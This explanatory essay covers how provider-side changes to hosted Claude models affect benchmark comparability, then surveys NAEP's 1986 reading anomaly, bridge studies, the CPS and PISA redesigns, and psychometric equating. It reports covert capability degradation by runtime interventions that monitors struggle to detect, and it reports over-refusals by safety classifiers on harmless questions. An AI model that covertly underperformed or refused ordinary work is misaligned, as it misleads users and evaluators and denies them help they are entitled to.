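A 3% drop in a single evaluation is easy to overlook, because two tests of the same model can differ by nearly as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, compares Anthropic's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a test by Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard. Both used the same agent program and effort setting, but Anthropic got 83% and Harbor 81%.

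According to Anthropic, none of the three changes affected people who called the API directly. They did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. A researcher who sent questions straight to Opus 4.6 in late March would have seen no difference, while one who tested the same model through Claude Code could have seen two of the changes at once. The second researcher was measuring the model and the product together, so the name "Opus 4.6" described only part of what was tested. Reporting the Claude Code version would have helped, since Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 and had resolved all three problems by version 2.1.116.

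In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to its published explanation. That defence is fair for the effort setting, which users heard about when it changed. Anthropic's account does not mention any such notice for the shorter answers. The explanation on 23 April let evaluators reinterpret results from March but came too late to prevent bad runs.

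### Interventions that depend on the request

The faults of 2025 affected requests more or less regardless of their subject. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard designed to depend on what the user asked. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, but with different safeguards. If a classifier, a separate AI system, detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

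Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. In the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would not fall back to another model but would keep answering, less effectively. This was a hidden intervention, a change in the model's answers, triggered by the content of a request, that the user cannot see. Anthropic had disclosed that such interventions existed, but it would not tell users when one had affected their answer.

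The card named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which a provider can apply to some requests and not others. LoRA, the form of training that outside monitors had the most trouble detecting in laboratory tests, is a type of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. All three methods let the provider keep the original weights while in effect running a different model for selected users.

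The revised system card called this "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. An outside tester who saw such failures would probably have attributed them to the model's ability.

In the card, Anthropic argued that its models might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but technical enforcement would also stop companies that ignored the terms. After the release, Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be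 narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies exaggerate risks to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic,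 worried about medical research that depends on AI.

These objections are mostly about who should control AI research, and Anthropic had a counterargument. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a narrower worry, that the secrecy would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model. Anthropic's reasons do not address this worry, because a safeguard hidden from the people it targets is also hidden from anyone measuring the model.

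### A rare trigger can cover most of a benchmark

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The effect on a general benchmark would be negligible. If 500 questions resembled ordinary traffic, the chance that any of them triggered the safeguards would be about 14%.

The safeguards could affect a benchmark on AI development much more than ordinary traffic. The card listed building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips as examples of what the safeguards targeted, and a test of AI research skills might well include all of these. If 300 of its 500 tasks triggered the intervention and the model's accuracy on those fell by 20 points, the overall score would drop by 12 points, or nearly seven standard errors. The same 20-point loss on affected requests would average 0.006 points across all of Anthropic's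 traffic.

Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent no more requests than average and accounted for nearly all the affected ones, about 30% or more of their requests would have triggered the safeguards. They may well be heavier users than average, which would lower the figure, but their rate would still have been far higher than the overall estimate of 0.03%.

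Repeating the test averages out noise, but it would not expose the problem, because a safeguard that responds to a question's content lowers the score in the same way each time. A monitor would not have detected it either, even with questions about pretraining, because the intervention had been in place since the model's release and there were no earlier answers to compare.

The error would also have been dangerous, because a hidden intervention would make the underlying model look less capable than it is. Evaluators test whether models can do AI research partly to judge how much those models might accelerate AI development. Anthropic could avoid this error by testing Mythos 5, which has the same weights without Fable 5's additional safeguards, but most outside evaluators could not.

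### From hidden to visible fallback

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologized for what it called the wrong trade-off and said flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

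Evaluators now see different behavior in Anthropic's apps and its API. In the revised system card, Anthropic (2026) explains that its apps switch to the latest Opus model and tell the user which model handled the request. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Developers can instead choose automatic fallback, and the response then records that it happened. Anthropic warned in its statement to Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Evaluators should still prefer this arrangement because it lets them count refusals that would otherwise be hidden.

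Testers have scored Fable 5's fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score. It found that about 8% of the tasks in its index fell back, mostly science questions, although Anthropic had put the average at under 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the refusal rate was about 35%.

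Fallback can lower a score by more than its frequency suggests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, scored 84.3%. If the fallback trials had shown only the average gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would have scored about 1.1 points below Mythos 5, but it scored 3.7 points below. The two models may differ most on the flagged tasks, or switching models halfway through a task may itself hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the difference, as the benchmark has only 89 tasks. Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the central task.

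The classifiers can change while the model name stays the same. The Understanding AI article reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

A larger change followed an interruption in service. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless programming requests. It then scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, the benchmark company Mercor's software engineering test, roughly 10 points below its June result. Its scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed. Opus 4.8, the older model used as the fallback, scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE. If fallback alone caused the drop, and the tasks that fell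 back were typical of the test, about half of all the tasks must have gone to Opus 4.8.

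## How did tests and surveys learn to tell real change from a changed instrument?

When Fable 5 lost about 10 points on APEX-SWE, evaluators knew that Anthropic had added a new classifier. In 1987 the people who ran the main national test of US schoolchildren found a fall in reading scores that was too large to believe and had no obvious cause. By 1990 researchers had traced most of the fall to the test itself, and the testers were measuring trends much more carefully. Two other large programmes, the US unemployment survey and the international PISA tests, later changed their instruments deliberately and planned experiments to measure the effect.

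### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of US students since 1969. It tests different students each time, so its trends compare, for example, the 17-year-olds of 1984 with those of 1986. Between those two years, estimated reading performance fell sharply among 17-year-olds, fell less among 9-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*).

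NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops in reading scores were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials asked commercial test publishers and state testing offices whether their own reading scores had fallen, and none had seen a similar decline. NAEP's scores in other subjects also looked normal. These comparisons were good evidence against a national collapse in reading, but they did not show what had gone wrong. Officials postponed their report on reading trends and went through possible causes, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day when some students were taking the test.

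There were many possible explanations, because NAEP had changed several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which had taken over the assessment in 1983, planned to redefine the age groups, test in one period instead of three, and assess four subjects. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more questions about their background. Reading questions from 1984 also appeared in different places in the 1986 booklets, next to different questions.

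These rearrangements had seemed safe because ETS used item response theory, a set of statistical models that place question difficulty and student ability on one scale. If each question's difficulty stays fixed, testers can move questions around and still compare scores. But if a question appeared near the front of the booklet in 1984 and after a long block of science questions in 1986, tired students might miss it more often. A model that still used the 1984 difficulty would then underestimate their reading ability.

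ETS first looked for the cause in the data it already had. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control "beyond any reasonable doubt". They could not rule out the changes in the assessment, alone or in combination, and concluded that the existing data could not show how large an effect those changes had. No reanalysis could separate that effect from a real change in the students, because the test and the students had changed at the same time.

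### Jeanne Chall's dissent

The US Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel. Most of its members agreed with ETS that achievement had not really fallen. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reports that they also found a much wider gap between strong and weak readers in 1986 than in 1984, which ETS had missed by concentrating on averages. The panel suspected that the earlier date and the additional background questions had hurt weaker students most.

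The panel also wondered whether the 1984 scores had been too high. States had introduced stricter graduation requirements in 1983, which might have led more weak students to drop out. Since NAEP no longer tested 17-year-olds outside school, their departure would have raised the average even if no student's reading had improved.

One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed with the main conclusion. She argued that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching. She thought schools' move away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, might have harmed weak 9-year-old readers. This would explain both the fall at age 9 and the wider spread of scores. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

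Chall's explanation fits the other ages less well. A change in how schools taught young children between 1984 and 1986 could hardly have caused an even steeper fall among 17-year-olds, who had learned to read a decade earlier. It also doesn't explain why 13-year-olds improved. Still, the panel could only argue about how plausible the explanation was until someone gave both versions of the test to similar students.

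### Giving the old and new tests together

During its 1988 assessment, NAEP gave the 1984 test to one group of students and the 1986 test to a comparable group. Both groups were tested in the same year and had attended the same schools, so any difference in their averages beyond chance had to come from the tests.

Let $O$ be the average score on the old test, from 1984, and $N$ the average on the new one, from 1986, with the year of testing as a subscript. The corrected change from 1984 to 1986 is

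$$(N_{86}-O_{84})-(N_{88}-O_{88})$$

The first bracket is the drop that alarmed NAEP. The second is the effect of the new test. If scores had fallen from 290 to 280, and in 1988 similar students scored 289 on the old test and 281 on the new one, the test would account for 8 of the 10 points and leave a real decline of 2. (These are invented figures.)

The correction makes the estimated change less precise. If each of the four averages had a standard error of 1.2 points, the corrected change would have a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 for a simple comparison of two years. The correction also assumes that the new test had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988. The effect of something peculiar to 1986, such as the Challenger disaster, would remain in the result and look like a change in reading ability.

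*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), reported that after the correction, reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages. By 1988 it had returned to its 1984 level. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the study attributed the original drop mainly to the new context in which students saw the old questions.

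So the change of test explained most, but not all, of the drop. The study did not establish why reading dipped in 1986 and then recovered, and its report called the results "not fully understood". NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, wrote that the drop had resulted "in part" from the order and context of the questions. Nearly three decades after the experiment, Haertel still thought the reasons might never be fully known.

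The original figures showed a slight rise in 13-year-olds' scores, but the corrected figures show a slight fall. If both are right, the 1986 test made 13-year-olds look better and the other two groups look worse. NAEP could not have corrected its trend by adding the same number of points to every score.

The experiment supports part of Chall's view, because the corrected figures show a small decline and the majority had said there was no real one. It does not show that she was right overall, because a lasting change in teaching would not have let scores recover within two years. The panel's suspicion about 1984 looks weaker in hindsight. Education Week (1990) reported that 17-year-olds improved again between 1984 and 1988, which would be surprising if the 1984 result had been a temporary peak.

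### The price of leaving a test alone

The 1990 study ended with a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. ETS's new contract already required extensive field tests of any new design. Lapointe admitted that this would slow changes but considered the delay reasonable.

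Nobody could apply the rule to the whole assessment for long, because schools change what they teach, and a test that stays the same gradually stops measuring what students are supposed to learn. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a "fundamental tension" between keeping the test up to date and keeping its results comparable, which NAEP addressed by running two assessments.

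NAEP had begun collecting parallel data in 1984, when ETS introduced its redesign but kept testing some students the old way. After the reading anomaly, NAEP separated the two programmes, according to Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The long-term trend assessment kept its old booklets and procedures, while the main assessment could change to reflect new ideas about teaching and testing. By the early 1990s the main assessment had changed so much that NAEP gave it new scales and started new trend lines.

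| | Main assessment | Long-term trend assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 4, 8 and 12 | Ages 9, 13 and 17 |
| Content | Revised several times since 1990 | Objectives from 1979–80 (reading) and 1981–82 (mathematics) |
| Questions | Many written answers | Mostly multiple choice |
| Start of reading trend | 1992 | 1971 |
| Start of mathematics trend | 1990 | 1973 |

The main and trend assessments do not always agree. In *NAEP Trends*, Beaton and Chromy (2010) put both sets of results on a common scale and fitted a straight line to each. In mathematics, fourth-graders on the main assessment gained 1.48 points a year, while 9-year-olds on the trend assessment gained 0.78, a difference of 7 points over a decade. The two trends differed significantly only in elementary and middle school mathematics, and reading showed no clear difference at any level.

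Students may have improved most at the newer kinds of mathematics, which only the main assessment covered well. Beaton and Chromy did not test this explanation, because they compared the two assessments' populations and methods and left the content of the questions to other researchers. Their result shows that two careful measurements of "mathematics" can give different rates of progress, but not that one of them is wrong.

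What a test measures can change even when its wording stays the same. Kolen cites an example from Zwick, a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science, so it no longer measured the same thing. In 1994 NAEP had to treat three of the 195 reading questions in the trend assessment as new because they no longer worked as they had before.

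Freezing a procedure also preserves its faults. The trend assessment long relied on the test administrator's judgement of each student's race, while the main assessment gave priority to students' own reports. Replacing the older method would have improved the classification but could have shifted each group's trends.

Some content eventually became too old to use. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, notes that the science assessment predated DNA testing and the Hubble telescope. NAEP dropped science from the trend assessment after 1999. It also dropped writing, where technical problems had made the results unreliable.

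Old questions that are reused to measure change also have to stay secret. In its early years, NAEP published about half of its questions after each assessment so the public could see what students could do. It kept the other half to measure change. In the 1970s, students scored higher on the published questions. Each release left NAEP with fewer questions it could safely reuse, which was one reason for its redesign in the 1980s.

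Keeping an old instrument in use costs money, and its funders may lose interest. NAEP postponed a trend assessment planned for 2016, mainly for budgetary reasons. In 2025 it tested only 9- and 13-year-olds because the Education Department did not fund the assessment at age 17, according to Anderson in *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading*.

### Bridge studies

Even the trend assessment eventually had to change. By 2004 the law required NAEP to offer testing accommodations to students with disabilities and those still learning English. NAEP took the opportunity to modernize the assessment in other ways. It stopped using tape recordings to pace students through the questions, removed "I don't know" from the possible answers and took the science questions out of the booklets.

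NAEP carried out a bridge study to protect the trend. In a bridge study, testers run the old and new procedures side by side and attribute any difference beyond chance to the switch. If the difference is small enough, they can ignore it. Otherwise they can use it to adjust the new scores, or end the old trend and start another. They usually give the old version to a smaller sample because they need it only for the comparison.

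NAEP took the reading anomaly seriously enough that, in its 2004 study, it kept science questions in the old-style booklets so that the reading and mathematics questions would appear in their usual surroundings. It did this even though it no longer intended to report science results. Results from the old and new versions differed by only a few points, and NAEP continued to report on the same scale.

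A small difference like this can result from larger effects that partly cancel out. Removing "I don't know" might raise scores by encouraging students to guess, while accommodations might lower the average by bringing in students whom NAEP would previously have excluded. If one change added 3 points and the other took away 2, comparing the old and new versions would show a gain of 1. Correcting for that 1 point would be enough for the national average, but it might be quite wrong for a group in which many students needed accommodations. This is one reason the 2004 study also examined the effect of accommodations separately.

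Each bridge also adds sampling error, which accumulates when a long trend crosses several of them. Five independent bridges, each with a standard error of 1 point, would together add an uncertainty of about 2.2 points. That is tolerable for a country that wants to know whether reading has improved since 1971, but error from a bridge is less tolerable when comparing the two neighbouring assessments it connects.

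### The 1994 redesign of the unemployment survey

The US government calculates its unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. In January 1994 it changed the questionnaire, and interviewers began using computers to collect answers. The old questionnaire asked whether people had done "any work at all" in the previous week, apart from housework. The new one asked whether they had done any work for pay. The same person might have answered the two questions differently in the same week.

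The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the effect of its new questionnaire and procedures before switching to them, which NAEP had not done in 1986. From July 1992 to December 1993, it used them in a separate survey of 12,000 households while the official survey continued with the old ones. After comparing the two surveys' averages for 1993, the Bureau expected the redesign to raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5. In a labour force of roughly 130 million, a 0.45-point increase would have added nearly 600,000 people to the unemployment count solely because the measurement had changed.

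The estimate depended on the two sets of households being alike. If the households in the parallel survey had more unemployment, or if their interviewers worked differently, the estimate would include that difference as if it were an effect of the questionnaire. A larger sample would not remove a systematic difference of this kind.

*The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) describes a parallel survey with two phases, the second of which addressed this weakness. After the official survey adopted the new procedures in January 1994, the parallel survey went back to the old ones, so the two samples had in effect exchanged instruments.

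The exchange helps because a difference between the samples now works in the opposite direction. Suppose the new questionnaire really adds 0.1 points to the unemployment rate, and the parallel sample shows 0.35 points more unemployment than the official one whichever questionnaire it uses. In the first phase, the new questionnaire appears to add 0.45 points. In the second, it appears to reduce unemployment by 0.25. The average of the two results is 0.1, the true effect. (Apart from the 0.45, these figures are invented.)

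With both phases included, the estimated effect on the overall unemployment rate fell to less than a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from zero. The first estimate was several times too high, even though it came from a large, well-planned experiment that ran for 18 months. *What's Really Wrong With the Unemployment Rate*, a Financial Advisor article published long after the redesign, still gives that first estimate of half a percentage point.

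The new questions had a tiny effect on the total, but the same article reports that they led the survey to count more women as employed and more as unemployed. These changes partly cancel out in the unemployment rate, but they matter to anyone who studies women's work.

The bureau's statisticians also tried a method that needed no second survey. *Predicting the National Unemployment Rate that the "old" CPS Would Have Produced* (Tiller and Welch, 1994) used time-series models to extend the old series into 1994 for comparison with the new survey's figures. This is much cheaper than interviewing 12,000 households, but if the economy had changed unexpectedly in January 1994, the change would have looked like an effect of the questionnaire. A forecast works best as a check on an experiment, or as a last resort when nobody can run the old instrument any more.

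### PISA's move from paper to computer

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compares the skills of 15-year-olds around the world in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). In 2015 most participating countries moved the test from paper to computers. Governments follow their PISA trends closely, so the organizers needed to know whether the same question was harder on a screen.

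They investigated this in a field trial the year before, randomly assigning students within participating schools to answer questions from earlier rounds on paper or on a computer. The two groups therefore differed only by chance, which avoided the problem that had spoiled the first estimate of the effect of the unemployment survey's redesign.

The organizers then pooled the results from many countries and compared the difficulty of each question in the two formats. They used the questions that were equally hard in both formats to connect the new results to the old scale. If a question was harder or easier on the computer, they gave its computer version a separate difficulty value. They applied the same values in every country.

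This last step caused a dispute. In 2018 the education researcher John Jerrim and colleagues analysed the trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden and found that students who used computers scored roughly 20 points lower than those who used paper. That gap was large compared with changes between rounds, on a PISA scale where one standard deviation is about 100 points. The official adjustment reduced the gap but did not remove it. In 2020 Alexander Robitzsch and colleagues re-examined the German results since 2000 and concluded that the move to computers could have seriously distorted the country's trend.

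The OECD had reason to use one adjustment for every country, because the field trial was meant to test the questions and its samples in any one country were small. With 400 students in each group, the standard error of the difference between paper and computer scores would be about 7 points, even before allowing for similarities among students at the same school. A separate correction for each country could therefore have introduced random errors as large as many of the changes that governments argue about.

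A single correction for all countries can be wrong for some of them. If it assumes that students score 5 points lower on a computer, but students in one country score 15 points lower, that country's results will appear to fall by 10 points even though its students know as much as before. Testing more students in other countries would not fix this error. The organizers had to choose between a precise correction that might be wrong for a particular country and a country-specific one that would be very uncertain.

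They could have avoided much of this dilemma by giving the paper test to a representative sample in each country during the 2015 main study, as NAEP had done with its old procedures in 2004. Such a full bridge study would have required countries to organize and pay for two tests at once.

### What the repairs required

All three programmes depended on knowing that the instrument had changed and when. NAEP came closest to not knowing. Its staff knew about the new booklets from the start but thought they were harmless, and recognized the problem only because the drop in scores was enormous. They would probably have officially recorded a 2-point fall as a slight decline in reading.

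The old instrument also had to remain usable. NAEP could reprint the 1984 booklets in 1988, and interviewers could return to the old unemployment questionnaire after a new one had replaced it in the official survey. Researchers could therefore repair a comparison after they found that something was wrong. An evaluator who discovers a suspicious change in a hosted model can do the same only while the provider still serves the earlier version.

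Finally, the testers decided who received which version. Where they could assign people at random, they did not need to know everything that might affect a score, because chance would spread those influences over both groups. PISA needed two groups of students because a student who has just answered a question on paper remembers it when it appears again on a screen. An AI evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the same stored essay to two judge models, provided both are still available.

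## What must stay fixed for two scores to be comparable?

NAEP could correct its reading trend because it still had both versions of the test and could give them to similar students. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, describes in general terms what such a comparison requires. The central condition is measurement invariance, which means that equal amounts of the measured quantity give the same distribution of scores on every occasion. If $X$ is the score, $\theta$ the quantity and $t$ the occasion, the condition is

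$$P(X\le x\mid\theta,t)=P(X\le x\mid\theta)$$

for every score, every value of $\theta$ and every occasion. Among students of equal reading ability, the year of the test should make no difference to the scores they are likely to get. The national average can still rise or fall, because the number of students at each level of ability can change.

Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, so researchers check the condition through a statistical model. For surveys and graded work they often use factor analysis, which treats the score on each item as a straight line plus noise:

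$$X_i=\nu_i+\lambda_i\theta+\varepsilon_i$$

An item could be a survey question or one criterion for marking essays. The intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected score when $\theta$ is zero, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises per unit of $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise.

Suppose a grader gives an average essay 3 marks and adds one mark for each unit of quality above average. If the intercept falls to 2.5, every essay loses half a mark, but the gaps between essays stay the same. If the loading falls to 0.5, two essays that used to be 2 marks apart are now only 1 apart. If only the noise grows, the average marks stay the same but each individual mark is less reliable. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance according to which of these changes they can rule out:

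| Level | What is the same on both occasions | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same quantities | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships between quantities |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Averages |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Averages, and the spread and reliability of scores |

If even configural invariance fails, the scores may describe different things, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out any comparison. To test the higher levels, researchers first fit the model separately to each occasion. They then set the loadings equal across occasions, then the intercepts, and check at each step whether the model fits clearly worse. The scores may pass only because the sample is too small to reveal a difference.

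*Psychological and Behavioral Pathways from Perceived Teacher Support to School Belonging* surveyed vocational students three times and found equal loadings but not consistently equal intercepts. It therefore studied how teacher support and belonging were related over time and did not compare their averages. A fall in the average belonging score could have meant that students felt less at home in their school, or only that they had begun to answer the questions differently.

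The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues think researchers rely too heavily on these tests. When nearly everyone in a group answers close to the top of a scale, the answers vary little and the loadings shrink, so a useful measure can fail the test because the groups really differ greatly. They prefer to check whether a measure relates to other facts about the groups as expected. Critics reply that this check already assumes the groups' scores are comparable.

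### Ability and difficulty

A straight line suits questions with right and wrong answers less well, because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The Rasch model, published by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960, uses log odds instead. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a student of ability $\theta$ and a question of difficulty $b$, the model is

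$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta-b$$

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes more flexible models that also allow for guessing and for differences in how sharply questions separate strong students from weak ones.

Adding any constant $c$ to both ability and difficulty leaves the result unchanged:

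$$(\theta+c)-(b+c)=\theta-b$$

If every student improved by 0.3 and every question became 0.3 harder, the students would get as many questions right as before, and analysts couldn't detect either change from any amount of test data. This doesn't matter for a single test, since analysts can set the zero point wherever they like, for instance at the average difficulty. To compare two occasions, they need the same zero point on both, so they have to assume that something stayed fixed. They usually choose an anchor set, which is a set of questions they believe have kept their difficulty.

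Suppose, for simplicity, that all students have the same ability on a given occasion. The share answering a question correctly rises from 50% to 62%, so the log odds of a correct answer rise from 0 to 0.49. The students may have improved by 0.49, the question may have become 0.49 easier, or both may have contributed. Over the same period, the share answering the anchor questions correctly rises from 50% to 55%, an increase of 0.20 in log odds. If the anchors are as difficult as before, the students improved by 0.20 and the question became 0.29 easier. Had its difficulty not changed, 55% of students would have answered it correctly.

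The anchors may have changed too. Each row of this table would produce exactly the same percentages:

| Change in the anchors | Real gain in ability | How much easier the question became |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 easier | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 easier | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 harder | 0.30 | 0.19 |

An analyst who trusts the anchors will always report the first row. If the anchors have become 0.10 easier, the analyst overstates the students' improvement by 0.10 and understates the change in the question by the same amount. More anchor questions of the same kind would not help if they had all become easier together, because the data show only how much the question changed relative to the anchors.

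Real students differ in ability, which changes the numbers but not the argument. If abilities had a standard deviation of 1, the anchors' rise from 50% to 55% would mean an improvement of about 0.24 instead of 0.20. Testing programmes use software that estimates the whole distribution of abilities.

### Finding the questions that moved

Psychometricians use the term "item parameter drift" for changes over time in a question's properties, such as its difficulty or how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. A question may become easier because its answer has leaked or schools have started to teach the topic, or harder because it refers to something students no longer know.

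Testers usually look for drift by comparing the shared, or anchor, questions with one another. *Technology-Based Assessment*, by Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), describes the common procedure. Analysts first assume that all the shared questions work as before, then look for outliers and questions that fit the statistical model badly, and stop treating those as shared.

Suppose the log odds of a correct answer on five anchor questions rise by 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.69. The average rise is 0.30, but it falls to 0.20 without the last question, whose rise is much larger than the others. Including that one drifting question would therefore inflate the estimated improvement by half.

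The procedure removes questions whose change in difficulty differs from that of the majority. If four of the five questions had leaked and become easier by similar amounts, the one sound question would look like the outlier. The analyst would remove it and keep the four leaked ones, whose changes in difficulty would match almost perfectly.

A statistical model that is too simple can also create false drift. Suppose one question separates strong and weak students more sharply than the others, so that the log odds of a correct answer rise by 1.5 for each unit of ability. When students improve by 0.20, this question's log odds rise by 0.30. The Rasch model assumes the same slope for every question, so the extra 0.10 would look like drift.

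### Linking two versions of a test

Testers often replace a whole test, not just a few questions. Equating places the scores from two versions on one scale, so that it no longer matters which version a student took. Moses lists six requirements for equating. The two versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions and with equally high reliability. The conversion between their scores must be the same for every population and must work in both directions. Students at any given level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version.

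The two tests must be equally reliable because a student who expects to fall just short of the pass mark would otherwise prefer the less reliable one, which offers a better chance of a lucky pass. Scores must also convert in both directions, which rules out ordinary statistical prediction because it pulls scores towards the average. If two tests have the same average and spread and correlate at 0.8, a student 10 points above average on one has a predicted score 8 points above average on the other. Predicting back from that score gives 6.4 points above average on the first test, not the original 10. Moses treats the requirements as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

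A simple form of equating matches the averages and standard deviations of the two versions. With $\mu$ for the averages and $\sigma$ for the standard deviations, a score $x$ on the new version becomes

$$\mu_{\text{old}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}(x-\mu_{\text{new}})$$

on the old scale. Suppose comparable students average 70 on the old version with a standard deviation of 10, and 64 on the new one with a standard deviation of 12. A new score of 76 then becomes 80, and a new score of 52 becomes 60. The stronger student gains 4 points and the weaker one 8, so adding the same number of points to everyone's score would have been wrong for both.

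The formula needs averages that reflect the tests and not the people who took them. In one design, the same people take both versions. This gives precise results from a small sample, but the people may be tired by the second test or have learned from the first. Testers can measure these effects by reversing the order for half the people.

Another design randomly assigns each person to one version, as PISA's field trial did. Nobody has to take two tests, but the comparison needs more people because chance differences between the groups add noise. If scores on the two versions correlate at 0.9, each group must be ten times as large as a single group taking both tests to estimate the difference in averages equally precisely.

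When the groups may differ in ability, for example because they took the test in different years, testers include the same set of questions, called anchors, in both versions. Moses gives a long-standing rule that the anchor set should contain at least 20 questions or 20% of the test. The set should also resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. Its questions should appear in similar positions in both versions, because moving them can affect scores, as happened with the 1986 reading test.

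Shared questions cannot reveal a change that affects all of them equally. Suppose one group takes a test on paper and another takes it on a computer, and the computer group scores lower on every shared question. The computer may make every question harder, or the computer group may be weaker. Bennett and colleagues call these two explanations "perfectly confounded".

Testers sometimes try to solve this problem by matching students on their background and earlier results. PARCC, a group of US states that shared school tests, used this method to compare its paper and computer versions and found mostly negligible differences. Later studies found that in at least some districts and states, students who took the paper version scored higher than the comparison had predicted. Bennett and colleagues think the matching may have failed, though the effect of the computer may also have varied between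 places or over time.

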